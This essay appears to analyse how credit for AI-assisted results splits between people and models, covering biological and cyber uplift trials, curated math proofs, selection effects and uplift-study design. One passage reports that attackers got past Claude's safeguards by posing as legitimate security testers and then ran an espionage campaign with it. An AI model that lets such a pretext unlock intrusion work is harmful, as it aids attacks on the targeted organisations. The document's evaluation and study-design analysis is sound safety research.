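OpenAI's thresholds also specify different operators, with novices for "High" biological capability and either an expert or no human for "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accordingly lists separate evaluations for the two levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity.

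### What the latest system cards test with people

Anthropic still tests its newest model with human teams. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, including those from two scenarios. In one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5.

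If the teams used all 16 hours, or about two working days, the graders' estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made them more than seven times as fast. But the estimate is a judgement, not a comparison with teams who attempted the work unaided. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Graders may judge better because they have no stake in feeling productive, but a few control teams would be more convincing.

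Operator skill still seems to matter with Mythos 5.2. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, though a single result could be luck. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The card describes subtle but pervasive failures in the model's judgement, such as overestimating how new a small variation is, which a specialist might catch. Teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, so their results may understate what they could do with the same model in better software.

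OpenAI's newer biology tests mostly evaluate the model alone. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several. One asks the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another tests whether it can develop new methods for computational biology. In a third, from the company Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from mistakes, with no human guidance after it started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so even a perfect score would not show what someone could do in a garage.

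OpenAI also tried an unusual compromise between testing novices and experts. Two leading experts in pandemic science imitated an attacker who lacked specialist knowledge by writing short, open-ended prompts to a version of Astra without safeguards. They found that the model was weak at combining known ideas into new threats.

Using experts to play novices is reasonable because untrained volunteers shouldn't be given dangerous ideas. But two experts' verdict is not a reliable upper or lower bound on how dangerous the model is. They can recognise a promising idea that a real novice would scroll past, which makes the model look more dangerous in a novice's hands than it is. Their deliberately simple prompts may also draw out less than a persistent attacker would get. Their verdict is best read as evidence of what the model offers without much prompting.

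### Unequal budgets for people and models

Anyone comparing a model working alone with people working alone has to decide what budget is fair for each. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview includes a task from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. The model had to predict how well RNA sequences would work and design better ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 skilled people from the American job market. On both prediction and design, the model's average was above the 75th percentile of those people but below the best of them.

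The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1, which faced the same task and limits, estimated that the people's resources were worth two to ten times as much as the model's, and worried that the test might therefore underestimate the model.

That is a fair concern, but money is only one way to compare budgets. A million tokens is several hundred thousand words, far more than anyone could read or write in three hours. Running the model with two, four and eight million tokens would be more informative, because it would show whether the score levels off. If the score keeps rising, the published result is only a lower bound on what the model can do alone.

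The task also does not measure uplift, because nobody did it with the model's help. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview could notably uplift teams that design sequences. This conclusion is plausible, since a team could hand the model the whole task, but it assumes the team would recognise when to do so.

### Did the AI do 90% of the attack?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI performed 80% to 90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. The AI's share of the work does not show how much of the attack it was responsible for.

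The share of steps depends on how someone counts them, since an agent's scan of a thousand servers can count as one step or a thousand. The people completed few steps, but those steps were hard to do without. They chose the targets, built the system through which Claude worked, and got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security testing.

Suppose the campaign needed both those people and the AI to succeed. The whole result would then come from their interaction, and the Shapley value would give half the credit to the people and half to the AI, whether the AI performed 10% of the steps or 90%.

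Now suppose the group could have broken into the same networks by hand, but more slowly. Then the AI caused none of the break-ins, and its uplift was in speed or in the number of targets. A state-sponsored group could probably have managed some of the break-ins without the AI, but nobody knows how many, because a real attack has no control arm.

The percentage is more useful as a clue to scale. If it referred to working time and people had previously done everything, an AI that took over a share p of the work would let the same staff run

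1 / (1 − p)

times as many attacks. That is five times as many at 80% and ten times as many at 90%, so Anthropic's range covers a factor of two. The formula also assumes that using the AI creates no new work. In this campaign it created some, because Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, and the attackers had to check its results.

At OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, the operator only sets a high-level goal, so a model that does even 90% of the work would not meet it. People made five important decisions in the campaign, so it does not show that Claude could have run it alone. Claude might have made those decisions just as well, but testing that would require a run without the people.

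### Novices or experts?

One reason to test novices is that untrained people far outnumber specialists, so even a small uplift among them can matter a great deal. For example, if a model added 1 percentage point to the success rate of 10,000 untrained attackers, it would cause 100 extra successes, while adding 20 points among 100 specialists would cause 20. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how many people would try. Novices were also the companies' main worry when current safeguards took shape. In June 2025, OpenAI expected its next models to be capable of "novice uplift", Fortune (2025) reported.

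Novice trials have also been informative. METR notes that the eight-week laboratory trial established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. Later trials can compare their results with that baseline.

The main objection to testing novices is that a null result may reflect their ability more than the model's. METR accepts this and points out that such a trial measures both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it. Participants may be slow to learn, and other people may later build software that makes the same model easier to use. Giving participants more practice and adding an arm that tests the model alone would both reduce the problem, though the model-alone arm can't show whether a novice could do the physical work.

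The argument for testing experts is that they are closer to the worst case. They can ask better questions and discard bad answers, and they are the only people with much chance of developing something new. Real suspects also include trained people. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. One example can't show how common such users are, but it does show that a threat model limited to amateurs is incomplete.

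Expert trials are harder to run. METR points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define for new research than for an established protocol, and that the work needs more oversight. Specialists may also show little uplift because they can already do the task. Measuring time saved would avoid this problem. Using harmless subjects such as bacteriophages would make the work safer, but researchers would have to argue that the results carry over to dangerous subjects.

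Whether to run a novice or an expert trial next should depend on which decision is still open. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past CB-1, and OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 High, so neither company needs another novice trial before applying the safeguards for those levels. It is still unclear whether their models can replace rare experts or greatly speed up a team that has them. METR called for pilot trials of expert uplift to begin now, and for these companies an expert trial is the better use of the next large study. Novice trials are still more urgent for developers who release a model's weights, because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights if a later trial finds a large uplift.

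## How much of a selected AI result is the model's work?

A trial counts every attempt, including the failures. But many of the best-known claims about AI rest on selected outputs, such as a proof, a poem or a laboratory protocol that people published because it was good. Such an output can be genuine and still reveal little about how often the model produces one like it, or how much of the work people did.

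People can contribute to a published result at five points.

**Where people enter a published result**

| Stage | What a person may do | What would show how much it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Choose one that suits the model | Results on every problem tried |
| Steering | Suggest an approach, or call off a bad one | The same model on the same problem without the suggestions |
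| Picking | Read several attempts and keep the best | An attempt drawn at random |
| Editing | Repair a gap or rewrite a passage | The unedited output |
| Checking | Find an error and send the model back | A count of the attempts that failed the check |

All five can take skill, so a novice with the same model may not be able to get a result that an expert helped produce.

### What picking does to a success rate

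If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Someone who sees only the success could easily think the model is reliable, when it needs an average of 50 attempts per success.

This works only if the attempts are independent. A 2% average could also mean that the model always solves 2% of problems and never solves the rest. In that case, 100 attempts at one problem are no better than one, and the result depends on which problem the person chose.

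Repeated attempts are also useless unless someone can recognise a good output. Suppose 2 of 100 outputs are good, and three different judges review them.

**Invented figures: what remains after judging 100 outputs**

| Judge | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Share of passed outputs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, and passes half of everything | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Passes 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
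| Makes no mistakes | 2 | 0 | 100% |

All three rows use the same model. Judging multiplies the odds that an output is good by the pass rate for good outputs divided by the pass rate for bad ones. The judge who passes 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones multiplies the odds by 18, from 2:98 to 36:98. For 90% of the selected outputs to be good, this judge could pass only about one in 500 bad outputs.

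### When a checker counts as part of the system

Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify every step. An automatic checker like this can count as part of the AI system because anyone who runs it with the model gets the same filtering, whether or not they understand the subject. Getting another success then takes only more computing.

Someone who uses a model doesn't also get the judgement of the expert who selected its results. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the next operator would need another expert to read about 50 attempts for each good one. A success that depended on an expert's choice is therefore the joint work of the expert and the model.

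Researchers who use an automatic checker can also report a success rate. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), an agent that wrote its proofs in Lean resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences (9%). The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each. If that is the price of an attempt, each solution cost about $10,000, because the researchers paid for about 39 attempts per solution.

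Even then, someone has to write the problem in Lean and check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Lean tests only whether a theorem follows, so a person usually decides whether it is worth publishing. Where no such checker exists, developers often use another LLM as the judge. That LLM is also part of the system, but it can pass bad outputs, as a person can.

### Poems picked by people and poems drawn at random

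*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2021) isolated the effect of human selection. The researchers gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the opening lines of human poems and had it write several continuations of each. People selected the best of GPT-2's poems in one condition, and the researchers drew one at random in the other. Participants then saw GPT-2's poem beside a human one and earned money for identifying which was which. They couldn't reliably tell them apart when people had selected GPT-2's poem, but they could when it had been drawn at random.

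The model was the same in both conditions, so the difference in results came from human selection. Anyone who saw only the selected poems would have given GPT-2 credit that partly belonged to the people who read its poems and rejected the weaker ones.

The result holds for GPT-2, but human selection was no longer necessary with later models. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, used the first poems that ChatGPT 3.5 produced in the style of ten famous poets, without picking among them. Their 1,634 participants correctly judged whether a poem was written by AI or a human 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in several ways and most of the participants were not poetry experts. Still, the change resembles what happened in chess, where human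 help once decided the result but became unnecessary as the machines improved.

### How many problems did the model fail to solve?

Choosing the problem can matter as much as choosing among attempts, and readers are less likely to notice it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no information on how many other problems had cost $2,000 without being solved. If the model had solved one problem in ten, each solution would have cost up to $20,000, including the failed attempts.

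OpenAI's next release, in October, included the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that an internal model produced 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the rate of full solutions was about 6%. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, and a gap that large shows that a rate means little without a description of the problems attempted.

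Solving six per cent of 4,000 major open problems is still more than any human mathematician could do. The success rate matters for predicting how well the model will do when someone brings it a problem of their own.

According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI also said that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. If so, people steered the model very little. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check this for the other 362. People did take part in the checking. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

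### What Alpöge and Claude each did

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude and described how in an announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

Alpöge chose the problem, which he had been preparing for since his student days. He also supplied the starting point, which was that in a simpler "toy setting" two quite different ideas had worked together to give an easy proof of a known result related to the hypothesis. He steered the work towards the situation in the real problem that most resembled this setting.

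From there, by Alpöge's account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He gives one example for mathematicians. An older argument by Stepanov settles a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system by counting the same zero many times. There is no obvious way to do this with whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude's work in the toy setting led them to try a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which imitates one extra count. Claude suggested using about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments.

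Claude also supplied expertise that Alpöge lacked. The proof depends on automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, a branch of number theory in which he says he has little mastery. He explains those parts by paraphrasing a summary Claude wrote, and he released the result before he had mastered the mathematics around it. He adds that he may have built some odd choices into the argument, so his steering may have hurt as well as helped.

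Claude's own account is a rough timeline from 6 October to 16 November, compiled from a search of the records. The entries are mostly brief notes on mathematical steps and rarely record who proposed what. The first entry notes a determinant (a kind of algebraic formula) that OpenAI had announced on 6 October, so a rival company's work also went into the proof.

Alpöge's account of who did what is probably fair in outline. He works for Anthropic, which benefits when Claude gets credit, but few mathematicians would give away credit for the most famous result in their field, and he includes unflattering details about what he didn't understand. The complete conversations would be better evidence than anyone's recollection of them.

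Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have done it alone, because the solution needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He is right that nobody typed in the problem and waited for the answer. But his claim is about what the model could do alone, and no one has reported running the same model for six weeks with the same computing and without Alpöge. The record also doesn't show that the model could have succeeded without him.

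Alpöge would almost certainly not have finished the proof by November without Claude, because it required mathematics he had little mastery of. If Claude could not have finished it alone by then either, the whole result comes from their interaction, and any percentage split would be a convention.

### A result found mostly with encouragement

An earlier Claude result involved much less steering. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude in the summer of 2026 to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude proved that at least 67.2% of them do, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it did not prove the full hypothesis.

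Claude first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and one instance of Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 others. Anthropic describes Sumner's part as mostly encouragement like "keep going".

A longer account, Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, gives the human a slightly larger role, calling it "thin in content and decisive in direction". Claude wrote the account from the logs, and no human edited it. The human offered three mathematical ideas, all of which failed. After the first day's work produced almost nothing, the human asked for more directions, and one of these led to a proof that at least half of the zeros lie on the line, which already beat the record. The human then wrote "Push it to 2/3", and Claude raised the proportion to two-thirds.

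That description seems fair. The coordinating instance had guessed the two-thirds request three minutes before it arrived, so making the request took no special insight. But without it, the run might well have stopped at one half. A script that replied "keep going" or "now improve the bound" whenever Claude stopped would show how much Sumner mattered, and would take little effort to try.

Most of the selection happened inside the system, and no person chose among its 60 instances. Two instances supplied the core ideas, 30 followed approaches to the hypothesis that failed or went unused, and 13 acted as referees. This internal checking was far from conclusive, since one referee put the chance that the two-thirds result held at only about 0.4. Two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts later examined the paper, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to produce a Lean proof.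 These people established that the result was correct after the ideas were already in place.

Subtracting one run from the other doesn't show that Alpöge contributed the remaining third of the zeros, because the runs differ in too many ways. Alpöge's run lasted about six weeks rather than a few days, started from an idea announced in October, and may have used a newer model. The August run does show that a person with no mathematical training could obtain a research result that specialists had missed, which is direct evidence of what novices can do with such a model. But it was a single run, and its operator had access to an unreleased model and a budget that allowed 31 million tokens of output.

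### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Alpöge's proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, is correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that four separate machine checks, including one with an independently written checker, finished without errors. It also explains why the formal theorems match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

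Those 17 million lines would be equally correct whether Alpöge had thought of every step or none of them. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, says that novelty, significance and human contribution "require separate evidence". Evidence of human contribution has to come from records of how people and the model worked.

In this case, the answer could affect who receives the $1 million that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for a proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI and that the institute had not yet decided who should receive the money, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

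### First Proof takes people out of the loop

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, tries to settle attribution in advance by controlling what people may do. Each round uses ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet made public, so no system can look up the solutions.

In the informal first round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted the problems, kept the answers encrypted for about a week, and asked participants to share complete transcripts. Nobody verified how much help the systems received.

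*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the help OpenAI staff gave the model. They sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising. After getting feedback from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI believed that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct. It had at first believed the same of another proof that turned out to be wrong, which shows that even skilled judges can accept a bad output.

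Those five proofs show what the model could do with help from OpenAI's staff. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the help, but it didn't say how many attempts there were, so readers can't work out what the model would have scored without that help.

In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours and one shot at the problems, with no further interaction. About 30 experts graded the anonymised solutions, and the organisers published the logs and costs. The third round kept the one-shot rule (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026).

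**Three rounds of First Proof**

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Human help after the start | Allowed and unverified | None | None |
| Grading | Informal discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with penalties for wrong answers |
| Best system | No official score | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The penalties shift some of the selection from people to the system. If a wrong answer lowers the score more than no answer, a system scores better when it can identify which of its proofs to withhold. Anthropic's entry left some problems unanswered in October.

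First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, built by a team of academics, solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil is a harness, meaning software that calls models many times and checks their work. Its designers contributed to the two extra solutions, but they published their code, so anyone can now get the same help without them, at about 50 times the cost of using the model directly. That makes a harness much more like an automatic checker than like an expert who works on the problems with the model.

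People still did a great deal before the test began. They found the questions, stated them precisely and knew that each had a short proof. A mathematician working on an open problem has no such assurance. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that they test only the last and best-defined stage of research.

One problem from June also shows a human contribution that a log of prompts would miss. Richard Schwartz had adapted the problem from a conjecture about paper Möbius bands, which he proved after working on it off and on for about four years. Three of the four systems solved the new problem, all by translating his published proof. Several solutions reused his phrasing and labels without citing him. The solutions count as autonomous under the rules because the systems had no human help, but the central idea was Schwartz's. He estimated that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof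 could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

### Autonomy levels, interaction cards and authors' names

Most AI-assisted mathematics happens outside controlled tests, so readers depend on what the people involved disclose. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a format for these disclosures. It sorts results into three levels of autonomy: mainly human work with some AI help, collaboration, and essentially autonomous work by the AI. A separate scale rates the significance of the mathematics, so that readers don't mistake an autonomous but trivial result for a breakthrough. They also proposed human-AI interaction cards, which summarise the important exchanges behind a result and accompany the full prompts and outputs.

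The cards are more useful than the levels. "Collaboration" would cover both the Riemann proof and a paper in which a model fixed one lemma. The August result is also hard to assign to a level. Its human supplied no mathematics that survived, which suggests autonomy, but did set the target that the final theorem met. A card could record the three failed suggestions and the request for two thirds, so readers could decide for themselves.

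Cards also have a weakness, because somebody has to choose which exchanges to include. Claude's account of the August run corrects two misattributions by the coordinating instance, which had credited one referee with a repair that another had proposed, and a second referee with a simplification that the original author had already written. Since even summaries written within days of the work can misattribute ideas, a card needs to be backed by the full log.

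An interaction card also describes only the successful run. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a broader template for capability claims, with blanks for the expense, the amount of human supervision, the tasks and fields, the success rate, and the quality of the output. The card helps fill in the amount of supervision, but the success rate has to come from a record of every attempt.

Authorship is a much less precise form of disclosure, and mathematicians disagree about it. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

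Part of the disagreement is about what an author's name is for. If it identifies who will explain the work and answer for mistakes, it makes sense to list only people, because a model can't take responsibility the way a colleague does. If it tells readers where the ideas came from, leaving Claude off the August paper would mislead them, though no list of names does this well. A company's name leaves out both the model and its operators, and "Claude" alone would leave out the employee who set the target. Papers could name only people as authors and attach a complete record of what the model did, which would satisfy most of the reasonable concerns on both sides.

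### Did GPT-5 improve a laboratory protocol by itself?

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to do more of the work between a model's idea and a confirmed result. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with the start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method for joining pieces of DNA and getting bacteria to take them up. The final protocol produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA.

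OpenAI first states that the only human intervention was carrying out the protocols and uploading the data. Its fuller description includes somewhat more:

- People chose a harmless task with a clear score and a cycle of one or two days, and their prompt ruled out certain ingredients.
- They answered the model's clarifying questions.
- They postponed reactions that needed materials the laboratory didn't have.
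- They retested the eight best reactions and ran control experiments on the new ingredients.

None of this gave the model its ideas. The prompts were the same in every round, and the reactions with the best results went into the next round, a selection rule that any laboratory could apply. OpenAI's claim that the new mechanism came from GPT-5 is well supported, though the word "only" is a little too strong.

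The rule for picking the best reactions was noisier than a proof checker, because the first screen measured each reaction only once. Suppose all 44 reactions that GPT-5 proposed over five rounds were only as good as the standard method, and measurements typically varied by 30%. By luck, the best of the 44 would still appear about two thirds better than the standard method. Human retesting mattered because it could expose such lucky results. Many of the eight best reactions showed smaller improvements on the second test, and OpenAI based its final figures on three replicates of each.

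The novel mechanism also accounts for only a small part of the 79-fold gain. The mechanism, which adds two proteins to help matching DNA strands find each other, improved the method 2.6-fold, while a change in handling the bacteria improved it 36-fold. GPT-5 proposed 13 such handling changes in a single round, and the best was to spin the cells down, remove half the liquid and mix them again. Researchers had already reported a similar approach that concentrates the cells at an earlier stage.

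The project doesn't measure uplift, because the figure of 79 compares two protocols rather than two ways of finding a protocol. Given 57 variations to test, an experienced biologist or a random search through plausible changes might have done better or worse. Adding either comparison would have used the same laboratory and cost little more than the original experiment.

OpenAI tested part of the human role by having a robot run one of the earlier improved protocols. The robot obtained a 2.13-fold improvement, compared with 2.39-fold for people, but its colony counts were about ten times lower. Skilled handling therefore affected the number of colonies far more than it affected which protocol performed better.

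### What does one true success prove?

People who publish curated results can fairly argue that if a system has really done something once, it can do it. Nobody proves the Riemann hypothesis by luck, and failed attempts would not make the proof less real. One success is also enough for some purposes, such as proving a theorem. A low average score can be more misleading than a curated success when a user can make many attempts and check them reliably.

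The defence applies to the whole system that succeeded. In November that system included Alpöge, a newly announced idea and an internal model. In February it included OpenAI's staff, who read several proofs and submitted one. The success proves that the model can do the task with this kind of help. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed or whether a different operator could repeat the result. The percentage of the work done by AI wouldn't show that either, just as it didn't for the cyberattack on 30 organisations.

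How serious the gap is depends on how well the next operator can check the model's output. Someone trying to break into a network finds out at once whether a stolen password works, so a model that succeeds in 2% of attempts could be dangerous in almost anyone's hands if attempts take little time or money. But many of the novices who tried to assemble DNA with a model's help couldn't recognise its bad advice in time. An expert's single success with the same model would have been a poor guide to the novices' results, because the expert could have rejected the bad advice before starting.

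## How should an uplift study be designed and reported?

In many uplift studies, researchers can't separate the human's contribution from the model's because they left out a comparison, often one that would have been easy to add. In a harmless example of a fuller study, participants receive ten years of messy bird-count records and have two hours to estimate how fast a species is declining. The researchers generated the records, so they know the true rate, and they planted some traps, such as a counting station that moved partway through. An attempt succeeds if the estimate is close enough to the true rate.

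### One design, step by step

The researchers recruit professional data analysts and people who have never analysed data. Before assigning anyone to an arm, they have everyone analyse a few small datasets without AI, which gives each person a solo skill score. Everyone also does one short task with an older chatbot, as a rough measure of how well they work with AI.

These measurements have to come before assignment. Jahani and colleagues compared two image generators, ranked participants by their performance in the experiment itself, and found that the newer model helped lower-ranked participants more. This shows that the upgrade narrowed the spread of results, but not that it helped people who started with less skill.

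Next, the researchers randomly split each skill group into three arms. The first has only the internet, the second has the internet and an older model, and the third has the internet and a newer model. Both model arms use the same chat window, and nobody tells participants which model they have. The software logs every prompt and reply.

Finally, the researchers run both models on the same records with no operator, using the same two-hour limit and software. They do this once by pasting in the instructions as written, which any novice could do, and once with the best setup they can build. If the novices score below the run with pasted instructions, they would have done better by handing over the whole task.

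**What each element is for**

| Element | Question it answers | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Arm without the model | How often would similar people succeed anyway? | No estimate of uplift |
| Two skill levels | Do novices and experts gain different amounts? | No basis for applying the result to the other group |
| Solo skill score before assignment | Do people who are better at the task gain more? | Solo skill and collaboration skill stay mixed together |
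| Model alone | What would the model do without these people? | No test of synergy, and no sign of how much help people failed to use |
| Two model versions | How much does a better model add for similar operators? | No clue to how quickly the result will age |
| Logged prompts | Did a failure start with the question, the answer or the person's use of it? | No replay, and little explanation of failures |

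If money runs short, the second model version is the best part to drop, because replaying prompts can partly replace it. The model-alone arm should stay, since it needs no participants.

The task also has to be one where people can improve on what the models do alone. The researchers should run the models on trial versions of the records and discard any kind of record that both models always solve. They then need to run the models again for the published score, because the kinds they kept will include some that the models failed only by chance.

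Control participants may also cheat by using the model. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that this is a bigger risk than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug. If a tenth of the novices in the control arm used the model, a true rise from 5% to 20% would look like a rise from 6.5% to 20%. Active Site's laboratory trial blocked LLMs on both the laptops and the network. Other experts suggested an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants could admit to cheating without penalty.

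### Why interactions need so many people

Suppose researchers divide N people equally among four groups: novices and experts, each with and without the model. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, each group's average has a variance of σ² / (N/4), or 4σ²/N.

The average uplift is half the sum of the two groups' uplifts:

½ × [(experts with − experts without) + (novices with − novices without)]

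The interaction is the difference between them:

(experts with − experts without) − (novices with − novices without)

The variances of independent errors add whether the terms are added or subtracted, so each expression in brackets has a variance of 4 × 4σ²/N = 16σ²/N. The average uplift is half of the sum, which cuts its variance to a quarter, 4σ²/N. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is 2σ/√N for the average uplift and 4σ/√N for the interaction.

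Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so an interaction as large as the average uplift needs four times the sample. If the interaction is only half as large, the standard error must be halved again, which brings the total to sixteen times the sample. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives three cases with the same average effect.

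**Sample needed for the interaction, from Gelman**

| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Interaction | Sample, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | The same |

The first row matches the invented study used throughout, where novices gained 15 points and experts 25. With that study's success rates, researchers would need about 130 people for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant average uplift, and about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting the interaction.

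The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size would have about a 74% chance of detecting the average uplift in the invented example, and about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. A significant result for the interaction would also mislead, because at 10% power only exaggerated estimates reach significance. In Gelman's simulation the exaggeration is more than threefold, so a significant estimate of the 10-point interaction would typically be about 34 points.

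Some researchers find a significant effect in one group but not in the other and conclude that the groups differ, which doesn't follow. The statistics blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many small interaction studies seem to succeed. Suppose novices gain 24 points and experts gain 12, each with a standard error of 10. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the two gains is 12 points with a standard error of about 14, which is not significant.

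Most decisions don't need the interaction, though. A company worried about novices needs to know the uplift among novices, and an employer of analysts needs to know it among analysts. In the invented study, about 145 novices and 110 experts would give an 80% chance of detecting each group's uplift separately. Adding a third arm for the second model raises the total to about 380. That is a sensible target, as long as the researchers say plainly that they can't tell whether uplift differs between the groups.

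Even 380 suitable people may be hard to find. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that compared access to a pre-release model with access to the internet. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After manual vetting, they had 527 usable teams across the four subjects. At that rate, 2,000 usable teams would require about 27,000 invitations.

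### Getting more from fewer people

Testing each person both with and without the model reduces the number of people needed the most, because comparing people with themselves largely cancels out the differences between them. If a person's two scores have a correlation of r, the design multiplies the number of people needed for the interaction by (1 − r) / 2. With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 people become 500. With no correlation, they become 1,000, but each does two tasks, so the study still needs 2,000 attempts.

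The main danger is that people learn something from the model and then use it in the unaided task. Customer support agents, for example, kept some of their improvement during outages of their AI tool. Putting the unaided task first prevents this but mixes the model's effect with the effect of practice. Randomizing the order and using different records each time is usually better. Comparing the two orders would then reveal a large carry-over.

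Participants also shouldn't choose their own tasks. In METR's second trial of software developers, many held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR is considering assigning each developer to one condition for all their work. This would reduce the task selection problem, but more developers would refuse to take part, and the study would lose the precision of comparing people with themselves. METR's other idea, giving everyone fixed tasks, is better for attribution because a model-alone arm can then attempt the same tasks. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made the time per task hard to measure. Scoring everything a person finishes in a day of fixed length would avoid that problem.

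Hierarchical models get more out of the same data by estimating effects for people, tasks and groups together. They pull the noisiest estimates towards the average, much as the item response model does with abilities. Active Site's main result had an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, while its pooled estimate across five tasks had one from 0.74 to 2.62. On a ratio scale the second is about half as wide, a gain in precision that would otherwise take nearly four times the participants. But the pooled estimate describes the effect on a typical task rather than on the whole procedure. Pooling also can't make up for having only 20 experts in a study, because the estimate for them would then come mostly from the novices' data.

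Intermediate milestones help when few people finish the task. In the bird study, graders could record whether each person removed duplicate records, noticed the moved station and chose a reasonable method. Each milestone needs a check that people can't pass by hedging, as some novices did when they ordered several pieces of DNA and happened to include the right ones.

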